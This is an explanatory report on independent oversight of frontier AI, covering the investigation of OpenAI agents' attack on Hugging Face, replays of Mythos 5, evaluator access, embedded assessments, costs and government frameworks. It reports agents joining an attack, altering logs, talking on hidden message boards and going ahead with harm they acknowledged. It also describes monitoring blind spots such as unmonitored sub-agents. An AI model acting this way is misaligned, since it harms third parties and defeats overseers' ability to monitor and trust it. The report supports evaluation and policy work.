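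The investigators then checked how complete the set was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity in the channel. Many transcripts lacked small parts, however, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of agent activity.

Three people could not have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens. Even at an average of one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 50 hours for each transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for all of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of the model) that OpenAI provided free. They also needed OpenAI to switch off the cyber classifiers that interfered with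 the analysis and to raise their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The investigators called these AI agents "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have overstated how innocent those agents were or how impressive their teamwork was. The investigators could check only part of the AI-written analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

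GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. All the altered records they found had small, obvious changes, but they could not rule out that agents had made others.

Some findings depend less on AI judgement than others. A simple text search found the agents that had used the channel, so the figure of about 1,200 is fairly secure. The number that joined the attack is less certain because it depends on how the AI agents classified what each one was doing. The explanations of why they joined are weaker still. Even the investigators misread some of the evidence, mistaking the name of one of the leading agents for a stage in a project until their third visit.

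The $400,000 comes to about $300 per transcript. The largest test costed earlier, in which 1,024 agents would do five tasks ten times each, would produce 51,200 transcripts. Analysing them at the same rate would cost about $15 million, more than four times the $3.35 million cost of running the agents. Routine checks should be much cheaper than an investigation in which researchers ask many questions about the same records, but a budget that covers only the agents' computing could still leave out a large part of the cost.

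### Replaying a run

Investigators can also rerun part of an incident. They give the model the record of its actions up to a certain point, let it continue, and repeat this many times. They can then change one fact in the record and see whether the model behaves differently.

AISI and Anthropic did this with the July incident and published their results on 23 October. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This is good evidence that the model itself made a difference, since all four faced a similar situation. But the replays started after Mythos 5 had already made several choices, so they don't show how often it would reach that point from the beginning.

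AISI used replays to test whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood its situation. It edited the summary of earlier events to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). When asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would, then went ahead. In its reasoning, it often justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated.

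In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on written reasoning to explain why the agents joined the attack. If Mythos 5 could write down a reason that did not affect what it did, the agents at OpenAI may have done so too. A replay could have tested some of those explanations, but the investigators could not use the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked researchers from accessing it.

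A group is also much harder to replay than a single agent. Investigators would have to restore every agent, the shared messages and files, and the order in which agents read them. A small difference in timing could change which agent answers a message first, and the group might then act differently. Investigators could more easily replay one agent with the messages it had received, then remove or change one message to see whether the agent would still have joined the attack. That would show how the message affected that agent, but not what the group would have done without it.

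Better records would make both kinds of investigation easier. The transcripts OpenAI supplied gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the action times, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. SC Media's commentary recommends that evaluators record the settings for every run, so that if they discover a fault months later, they can tell which runs it affected.

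In October 2026, AISI released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. To follow a group of agents, evaluators would also need to record which agents read each message and when. Wijk and colleagues had to work out much of this afterwards by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them.

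## The access, staff and money that independent evaluators need

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw only what OpenAI gave them, and most outside testers see even less. How much evaluators can learn depends on the access a developer grants them, their staff and the computing they can pay for. Testing a group of agents takes more of all three than testing a single agent.

### What each kind of access can show

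Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs to a model and study its outputs, usually through the same remote connection (API) that customers' software uses. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's intermediate steps, such as its written reasoning. White-box access adds the model's weights, architecture and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, source code, logs, internal documents and versions without safety training. Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to interview staff.

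The definitions are theirs. Most of the questions in this table follow from what evaluators would be able to see.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can this version do the task under these conditions? | If it failed, was it unable to do the task or holding back? |
| Grey-box | Did the model write that it suspected a test or planned to cheat? | Did anything it left unwritten affect what it did? |
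| White-box | Do its internal computations point to an ability its answers don't show? | How did training produce this, and how does the company use the model? |
| Outside-the-box | Which training data or missing safeguard explains the behaviour? | Are the records complete, and do staff follow the written rules? |
| Staff interviews | How do people make decisions in practice? | What do staff not know, or prefer not to mention? |

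Deeper access can reveal behaviour that evaluators would otherwise miss. METR found that automated monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning and 52% when they could not, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper also explains why evaluators might want versions of a model saved during training. While OpenAI was training o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. In other models, such behaviour could rise during training and then disappear from the written reasoning, so a tester who received only the finished model would miss it.

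Documents can mislead evaluators who cannot check them. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cyber evaluations in which agents attacked Hugging Face. The figure may well have been correct, but the unmonitored traffic included some of the riskiest work.

Evaluators can also test one model accurately and still learn little about the company as a whole. Developers keep many versions, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor examines the best-known system and misses a riskier one.

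As of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely or never received training data, model internals or even basic documents about training. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI soon provided more for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents that developers use internally. The four companies answered a detailed questionnaire and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Compiling such a list would have been difficult for a tester with only an API.

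### What a group of agents adds

To test a group of agents, evaluators need several things that they don't need to test one model. Some appear in published proposals, and others follow from the experiments and incidents described earlier.

| What evaluators need | Why they need it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own harness | A team can succeed in one harness and fail in another | Reasoning from the team experiments |
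| High rate limits | Hundreds of agents use the model at once | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*; the amounts below are calculated |
| The real number of agents | Small groups can miss what large ones do | Reasoning |
| The agents' permissions | They determine what the agents could damage | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* |
| Messages, with times and readers | One agent's request can explain another's action | Reasoning from the Hugging Face investigation |
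| The ability to rerun events | Evaluators can then test an explanation | The Decoder for individual models; reasoning for whole groups |

Another argument for giving evaluators access to the harness is Brundage and colleagues' warning that safe components can make an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm when software links many of its actions together. A developer could let evaluators run its harness without giving them the source code. The evaluators could then measure how well a team of agents performs, but might not be able to tell why it fails.

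AISI's results on Zero Energy give a rough idea of the rate limits evaluators need. In its median run, GPT-6.2 Astra used about 79,000 tokens a minute. At that rate, 128 agents need about 10 million tokens a minute and 1,024 need about 81 million. OpenAI first allowed the Hugging Face investigators 40 million tokens a minute, enough for about 500 such agents. It later allowed 400 million, enough for about 5,000, which is half the number OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Agents use tokens at different rates on other tasks, but a limit meant for testing one agent could easily make it impossible to test a large group.

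Evaluators also need to know what the agents can access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests checking whether each agent's permissions match its task, and whether agents could get passwords or computing power they were not given. METR found that some developers track their internal use of computing power more thoroughly than others. A company with poor records may not know exactly how many agents it is running, so evaluators should check its count against the computing logs.

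Evaluators also need reliable logs. In the Hugging Face investigation, agents had altered records in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Developers would need to store a separate record of messages and actions where agents can't change it, and let evaluators compare it with the transcripts.

METR wants independent researchers investigating an incident to be able to run every model involved and see whether it behaves the same way in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the original environment, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough investigation, they could remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If many agents were involved, the developer would also have to preserve the agents' shared files and messages.

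### Assessments inside the company

Much of this access is hard to provide through an API. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and seven colleagues, proposes bringing evaluators into the company instead. Their access to systems, staff and private information would be comparable to that of employees who assess similar risks, or of senior alignment researchers. They would usually work in the developer's offices.

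The paper lists five expected benefits. Evaluators could use sensitive systems on the company's own equipment, which is safer than opening them to the internet. They could examine risks that depend on how the company uses its models, and follow up surprising results by asking the people who built the system. They might find weaknesses before an incident, and after one they could start investigating without first negotiating access and learning how everything works.

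Developers and evaluators would have to settle seven questions before they start:

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring, security controls, model alignment and other areas | At least the three areas named |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
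| When do they investigate? | When invited, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
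| Who deals with serious findings? | No set person, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board |

The three areas in the minimum scope cover different ways a company can lose control of its agents. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the company watches all important activity, notices harmful behaviour, and reviews alarms in time to prevent damage. For security controls, they would test whether agents could get past their limits if monitoring failed. For alignment, they would study whether a model acts as intended during training and use. They would also ask technical staff whether they expect current alignment methods to work on the models of the next three, six and twelve months.

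Charnock and his colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously because companies keep changing their models, tools and monitoring. The pace of progress is another reason. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 68% in three months, so even a quarterly report may describe models much weaker than the company's newest. Evaluators who are still working with the company can tell it about a new problem the same day.

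A long stay could also make evaluators less independent, as they get to know the staff and come to see problems the way the company does. The company could ask for new evaluators from time to time, but each would need months to learn its systems. The paper's alternative is to have colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings. This seems better while qualified people are scarce, provided the reviewers can see enough of the evidence to disagree.

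### METR's pilot at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in early 2026. According to its account, published on 26 March, one staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents.

METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One was a bug that prevented monitoring of agents started by other agents, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours of METR finding it. METR thought another weakness would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

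The bug is especially relevant to groups of agents because a company could monitor every agent its staff start and still miss most of the work if those agents delegate it to other agents. An evaluator testing Anthropic's public models through an API would have had no reason to discover the bug.

But one person could cover only part of the system in three weeks. METR's public account doesn't describe any test of whether staff reviewed alarms quickly enough. The assessment was a single visit, with only a tentative plan to return. It showed that a small embedded team can find serious faults quickly, but not how many other faults remained.

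### Secrets, lawsuits and staff time

Developers have reason to worry about secrets, because evaluators working in their offices may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and staff may tell them more in person than they would in writing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, recording what they open, giving them company computers and checking what they take with them. Evaluators could also be required to wait before joining a competitor. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Under a similar rule, an embedded evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee who can go straight to a rival.

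Some of these measures would also make the assessment worse. Evaluators who need an escort or separate permission for every system can only look for problems they already suspect. The weakness METR described as hard to notice was found through detailed knowledge of how Anthropic's systems worked. Companies could protect their secrets with less harm to the assessment by allowing broad access in the office and strictly controlling what leaves it.

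Technology may eventually make some visits unnecessary. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and AISI to test a way of running evaluations on protected hardware. The method is meant to safeguard both the model and the evaluators' tests. But according to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had used only small systems that were not in production.

Legal exposure is harder to avoid. If evaluators write down that a company's monitoring failed, a court may order the company to hand over the report. A court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Developers and evaluators can agree in advance to warn each other about such orders and to ask courts to keep sensitive details confidential. Those steps protect some information, but the company still faces consequences for the failure.

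Charnock and his colleagues think developers largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would give outsiders little assurance. That is a good argument for assessments but a weaker one for leaving them voluntary, because a company that volunteers creates evidence others can use against it, which puts it at a disadvantage to competitors that refuse. Requiring assessments of every frontier developer would remove that disadvantage.

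The demand on staff time looks more manageable. Company staff have to prepare computers, answer questions and explain systems, but a standard contract and one coordinator for requests would save some of that work. Tests on live systems could also trigger false alarms. The company could label the evaluators' activity so that staff can ignore those alarms, but then the evaluators wouldn't learn how staff respond to a real one.

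Incidents take staff time too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Preventing even one such incident could justify a lot of time spent helping evaluators. According to the paper, the burden will probably be relatively greater for the evaluators, because there are few evaluation organisations and they may have to take people off pre-release tests to staff an embedded team.

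### What had started by December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's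 *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic has a reason to keep each of these private, but without customer data, METR probably can't see how customers combine agents in their own products. It can still test how a model behaves, but without seeing the architecture it will find it harder to judge whether a new design makes the model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

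Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, with different publication rights. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level. SecureBio is at the lowest level, for narrow reviews, and is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

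OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four assessors for what it called a first phase, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and the planned investigations, but argued that this was not the employee-like access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI might be retreating from Altman's stronger promise, though he hoped the first phase would lead to the promised access.

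By the start of December, METR's team had been working at Anthropic for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's agreements were two weeks old. Charnock and his colleagues recommend quarterly reports, so METR's first would be due around mid-January 2027.

### Six people and thousands of agents

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison shows how small the team is. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks get whole teams of examiners backed by decades of established practice. Krell may have an interest in larger audits because his company sells security services, but the staff numbers support his concern.

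Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform in August, or about 5,000 for each of the six evaluators on METR's team. At 50 hours per one-million-token transcript, the six could read about 58 transcripts in 60 working days if they did nothing else. Even if they chose those transcripts at random and found no misbehaviour, it could still occur in about 5% of the rest.

The evaluators could learn more by testing the monitors that read the transcripts. They could insert 300 examples of harmful behaviour into the company's normal traffic and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught all 300, they would probably miss fewer than about 1% of similar cases. This test takes far less reading, but it only works if the examples resemble what real agents do. Some examples would have to involve several agents, because when the problem lies in how agents work together,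 each transcript might look harmless on its own.

The team could also use AI to read more transcripts, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but it would need a large computing budget and time to check a sample of the results.

Six people may be enough to find important faults in the areas they choose to examine, but not to support a claim that the rest of the company is safe. American nuclear regulators station at least two inspectors at every plant, but a nuclear plant changes much more slowly than an AI company, where staff may deploy a new model or give agents new tools from one week to the next. Krell suggests that Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable. It would also be sensible to add them as the number of agents grows and as those agents can reach more separate systems.

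Tom's Hardware counted five developers as taking part in American government testing. Placing six evaluators in each would require 30 people who understand AI training, security and how to run a reliable experiment. If METR supplied many of them, it would have fewer people to update its time horizon estimates or test models before release, unless it could hire quickly.

### What the work costs

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which combine access with the time and effort evaluators put in. They also estimated the costs in January 2026, but stressed that these estimates were very uncertain.

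| Level of assurance | Typical length | What evaluators can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Hidden systems and deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Several months | Carelessness and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
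| High | Several years | Most concealment and undisclosed large training runs | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new ways of avoiding detection | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers recommended limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as the next goal for the leading companies. They considered the two higher levels impractical at the time. METR has the kind of continuing access at Anthropic that they describe for high assurance, but it lacks the authority to examine everything.

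Large tests of groups of agents could cost more than an entire assessment of this kind. The $3.9 million of computing in the earlier example would pay for at least six limited assessments. Even the cheaper version, at about $890,000, costs more than one.

The difference grows when an evaluator tests many models. AISI has studied about 15 systems a year. Here is what 15 assessments or tests would cost at the same prices:

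| Work on 15 models a year | Approximate annual cost |
|---|---|
| Limited assessment of each | $4.5 million–$9 million |
| Moderate assessment of each | At least $15 million |
| Cheaper group test of each | $13 million in computing |
| Full group test of each | $59 million in computing |

The group tests can't replace the assessments, because they don't cover staff, interviews or most other risks. An evaluator would need roughly $18 million to $22 million a year to run the cheaper group tests and do limited assessments of all 15 models. That excludes the cost of analysing the group transcripts and building new tests.

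A public evaluator such as AISI, CAISI or the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, would also have to pay for its other work. It could save most of the money by giving the full group test to only two models a year, at a cost of about $7.8 million. It might choose the models that developers plan to run in the largest groups, or those that improve most on their predecessors. The risk is that a developer could make an untested model much more capable as a team by changing its harness.

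Developers could reduce the bill further by providing computing at cost. The example uses the prices an outside user would pay, and a developer presumably pays less to run its own models. But testers would still compete with customers and researchers for the same computers, and even a large discount is of little use if the computers only become available after the release.

### Pay, security clearance and free credits

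Evaluators need skilled staff to make use of money for computing. Brundage and colleagues expect private auditors to pay more than government agencies and to grow faster. Some of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies, and the researchers say audit leaders should not own shares in the company they audit. That could rule out an audit job in the short term for a former employee of a private company whose shares are hard to sell.

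The rules that protect developers' secrets also make hiring harder. An evaluator who can't join a competitor for a year gives up some of the best-paid jobs in the field. Evaluation organizations could compensate staff for that year or, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, use the developer's recent employees as specialists on narrow questions while others lead the audit. Using recent employees would widen the pool of experts, but someone with fewer ties to the company would have to check their conclusions.

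Security clearance could narrow the pool further. Brundage and colleagues expect that some evaluators will need it for the highest level of assurance, and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An evaluator's expert on agent coordination might then be barred from the classified part of a test, leaving it to a cleared official who doesn't know how the harness works. One solution is to give a small cleared group access to the sensitive material while the rest of the team designs the methods and analyses the material that can be shared.

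Many evaluators also rely on developers for computing power. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators $400,000 in credits, which let them do work they might not otherwise have afforded. But an evaluator that needs new credits for each project may hesitate to criticise the company that provides them, even without a threat. A developer that grants access to every document can also limit an investigation by providing too little computing power to analyse them.

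Financial auditors face a similar problem, and often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual income as the point at which fees from one client threaten its independence. Credits are not ordinary income, but under the 10% threshold, $400,000 in credits would raise concern at any evaluator with annual income below $4 million. Brundage and colleagues note that such a limit may be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few companies to audit.

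A fixed computing allowance, agreed before the work begins and available whatever the findings, would remove some of the pressure on evaluators. They could also run part of their analysis on models with public weights, using computers they control. Those models may be less capable than the developer's, but evaluators could use them to check results from a model made by the company under investigation.

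Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to fund high-assurance audits. Government funding or a common fund would meet this condition, but a developer would still have to give evaluators enough access to its model to test large groups of agents. An evaluator with all its salaries paid by a neutral source could still lack the access needed to run 1,024 agents.

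## Who sets the terms of a test, who publishes it and who can act on it

An evaluator that pays its own way can still depend on the developer for almost everything else. The developer may choose the questions, supply the records and edit the report, then decide whether to do anything about the findings. Independence is easier to judge as five separate powers:

1. choosing the scope, meaning the questions, models and dates to examine
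2. getting the evidence, including records the developer would rather keep private
3. controlling the text of the published report
4. having a source of money other than the developer
5. triggering a consequence when the findings are bad

Suppose a restaurant owner invites a food inspector in, shows him the dining room but not the kitchen, and asks to see his report before anyone else does. He takes no fee, and everything he writes may be true, but customers still learn nothing about the kitchen. He also can't close the restaurant if he sees a rat.

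### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

OpenAI had the most control over the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July 2026, and nearly all the data that Wijk and colleagues reviewed came from 7 July or later. The investigators could not examine agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training, which OpenAI says had gone on since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, which OpenAI also reported.

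OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for incidents like this. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The request was reasonable, since the impossible tasks turned out to matter. But the agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had led to this behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation.

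The choice of questions probably limited the investigation more than the agreed period did. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Casar (2026) wrote that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that OpenAI let its evaluations continue both times. Both dates fall within the agreed period, but the investigators had no mandate to ask why nobody had stopped the tests, which is the first thing a regulator would want to know.

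The investigators had more success obtaining evidence. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit and extended the work when the data proved incomplete, but each extension was OpenAI's decision. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had edited the transcripts before handing them over, although they saw no sign of redaction.

The investigators took no payment, which is METR's standard policy, and used OpenAI's free credits for the analysis, so nobody's salary depended on the findings. An evaluator doing similar work after the next incident will still need a developer to give it access and probably to provide the computing. The investigators could not order OpenAI to change anything.

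### Who controls the text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. In one marked passage, it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, to protect its intellectual property.

The investigators stated at the top of the report that, apart from the passages they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement protected them by giving them some leverage. If OpenAI had removed an important fact and refused to let them acknowledge the gap, they could have changed the statement, and readers would have known that something was missing.

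However, the statement covers only what mattered to the investigators' own conclusions. OpenAI could have removed a serious fact about its safeguards without making the statement false, because the safeguards were out of scope. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers can't tell which of those changes corrected mistakes and which softened criticism.

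METR has worked under stricter terms. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, METR reviewed the company's tests of whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. OpenAI kept the scope of the review narrow, and METR made 17 recommendations within it. METR (2025) published its account in October and disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit the post to OpenAI for approval.

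In a different kind of review, published the same month for Anthropic, METR judged whether the company had fairly redacted the public version of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. It also criticised the report's substance. For example, Anthropic claimed that the model couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks but hadn't made clear which tasks it meant. A reviewer who sees the full text can tell the public whether a company is hiding something important without revealing what it is.

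By early 2026 the terms had improved further. METR reported more editorial independence in its study of four developers' internal agents than in previous external evaluations. But METR had to negotiate those terms, and a developer could offer worse ones next time.

### The dispute over the terms

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation in the way that the Hugging Face investigation was limited. Kahn (2026) agreed in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* and called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence.

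Two other critics, Arnold and Llerena, made a similar case, noting that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. According to Common Dreams, they want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can issue subpoenas. The new body could demand documents and testimony, and bring in outside experts such as METR. The same researchers might well do the work, but OpenAI would no longer set the limits of the investigation.

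A developer can use careful answers to some questions to avoid answering others. Members of Congress objected to how OpenAI used the investigation. In August, Casar asked the company for its logs. OpenAI referred him to several published sources, including the METR and Redwood report, but did not provide the logs. Casar replied that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He was still waiting to hear how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access and how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework.

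Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything they requested. He cited outside researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently made by OpenAI's agents over several weeks. Wijk and colleagues had noticed agents communicating outside the main message board, but judged this a small share of the relevant traffic. Their estimate covered only one week in July, so it doesn't measure how much took place before then.

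Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the incident in September. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The investigators' statement on redactions doesn't apply to OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication and had not checked.

The investigators said in their original report, not in a later reply to critics, that the exercise set "an excellent precedent". They thought it was valuable to bring in outsiders early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. OpenAI also let them read the agents' unedited reasoning, which companies rarely show to anyone.

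Some of the critics' best arguments concern the fixed dates, the excluded questions and the missing model, which they know about because OpenAI let the investigators describe them. The investigation set a useful precedent for access but a poor one for scope, because OpenAI could stop outsiders from examining some of its failures. After a more embarrassing incident, a developer could decline to invite any investigators.

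### The unpublished American framework

The US government sets the scope of its own tests, but developers choose whether to take part. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified way to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), they also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access for up to 30 days. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out.

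On 3 August the White House said it had met its deadline, but would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials went through it with selected companies the next day. Uninvited companies and America's allies had to rely on leaks.

People briefed at those meetings described the framework's main terms to Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework exempts open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. The tests assess only cyber capabilities, according to *US finalises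 voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Thirty days is about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But 30 days is the maximum, and the period ends when the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", who get it before the public does. Testers could in principle continue while only those partners have it.

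Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That reduces the risk that the public gets a different version from the one tested, as happened with AISI's early results for Mythos Preview. But by then the developer's own staff may have used the model for weeks, so testers would also need an earlier version.

None of the reported terms covers groups of agents. They apply to a model, so a developer that gave an approved model a much better harness would apparently have no reason to return for another review. The full text may deal with this, but outsiders can't read it.

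The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry officials most. Those reasons don't apply to the testing procedure. The government could publish who reviews a model, how long they have, how a company can challenge a result and what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell how voluntary the process is. The order gives the government no power to block a release, yet the administration reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. A company that depends on the government for contracts or goodwill may feel it has to comply. It then faces something close to a licensing system, but without published criteria or an obvious way to appeal.

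### Who checks the government's tests

Mingyan Liu points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that, under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set the classified standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. If the standard is wrong, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to notice.

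Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledges that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already exist.

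The proposal would do more to make the tests independent of developers than of the government. The assessors would be checking the work of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, their main sponsor. They could still catch technical errors, but they would find it harder to object if officials set the threshold too high to avoid delaying an American company, or too low to put pressure on one they disliked.

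Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Companies that run power grids or banks could use early access to a model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get the model. Without published criteria, a rejected company can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked political connections. NIST would develop the criteria with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and publishing them would not expose the classified test.

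### Laws that require outside checks

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits. They must also publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

The Illinois audits check compliance rather than measure what a model can do. An auditor could find that a company followed all its safety procedures even though its newest model had dangerous abilities that nobody had tested for. The law is stronger on publication, because a developer can't keep the whole audit private. It gives developers more financial influence, because they commission the auditors, as companies do for ordinary financial audits. In both cases, an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

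The first audits come almost 18 months after the law's signing. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow more than twentyfold in that time. A general duty to hire an auditor won't go out of date as quickly as a particular test, but any technical requirements regulators settle on now could be very outdated by 2028.

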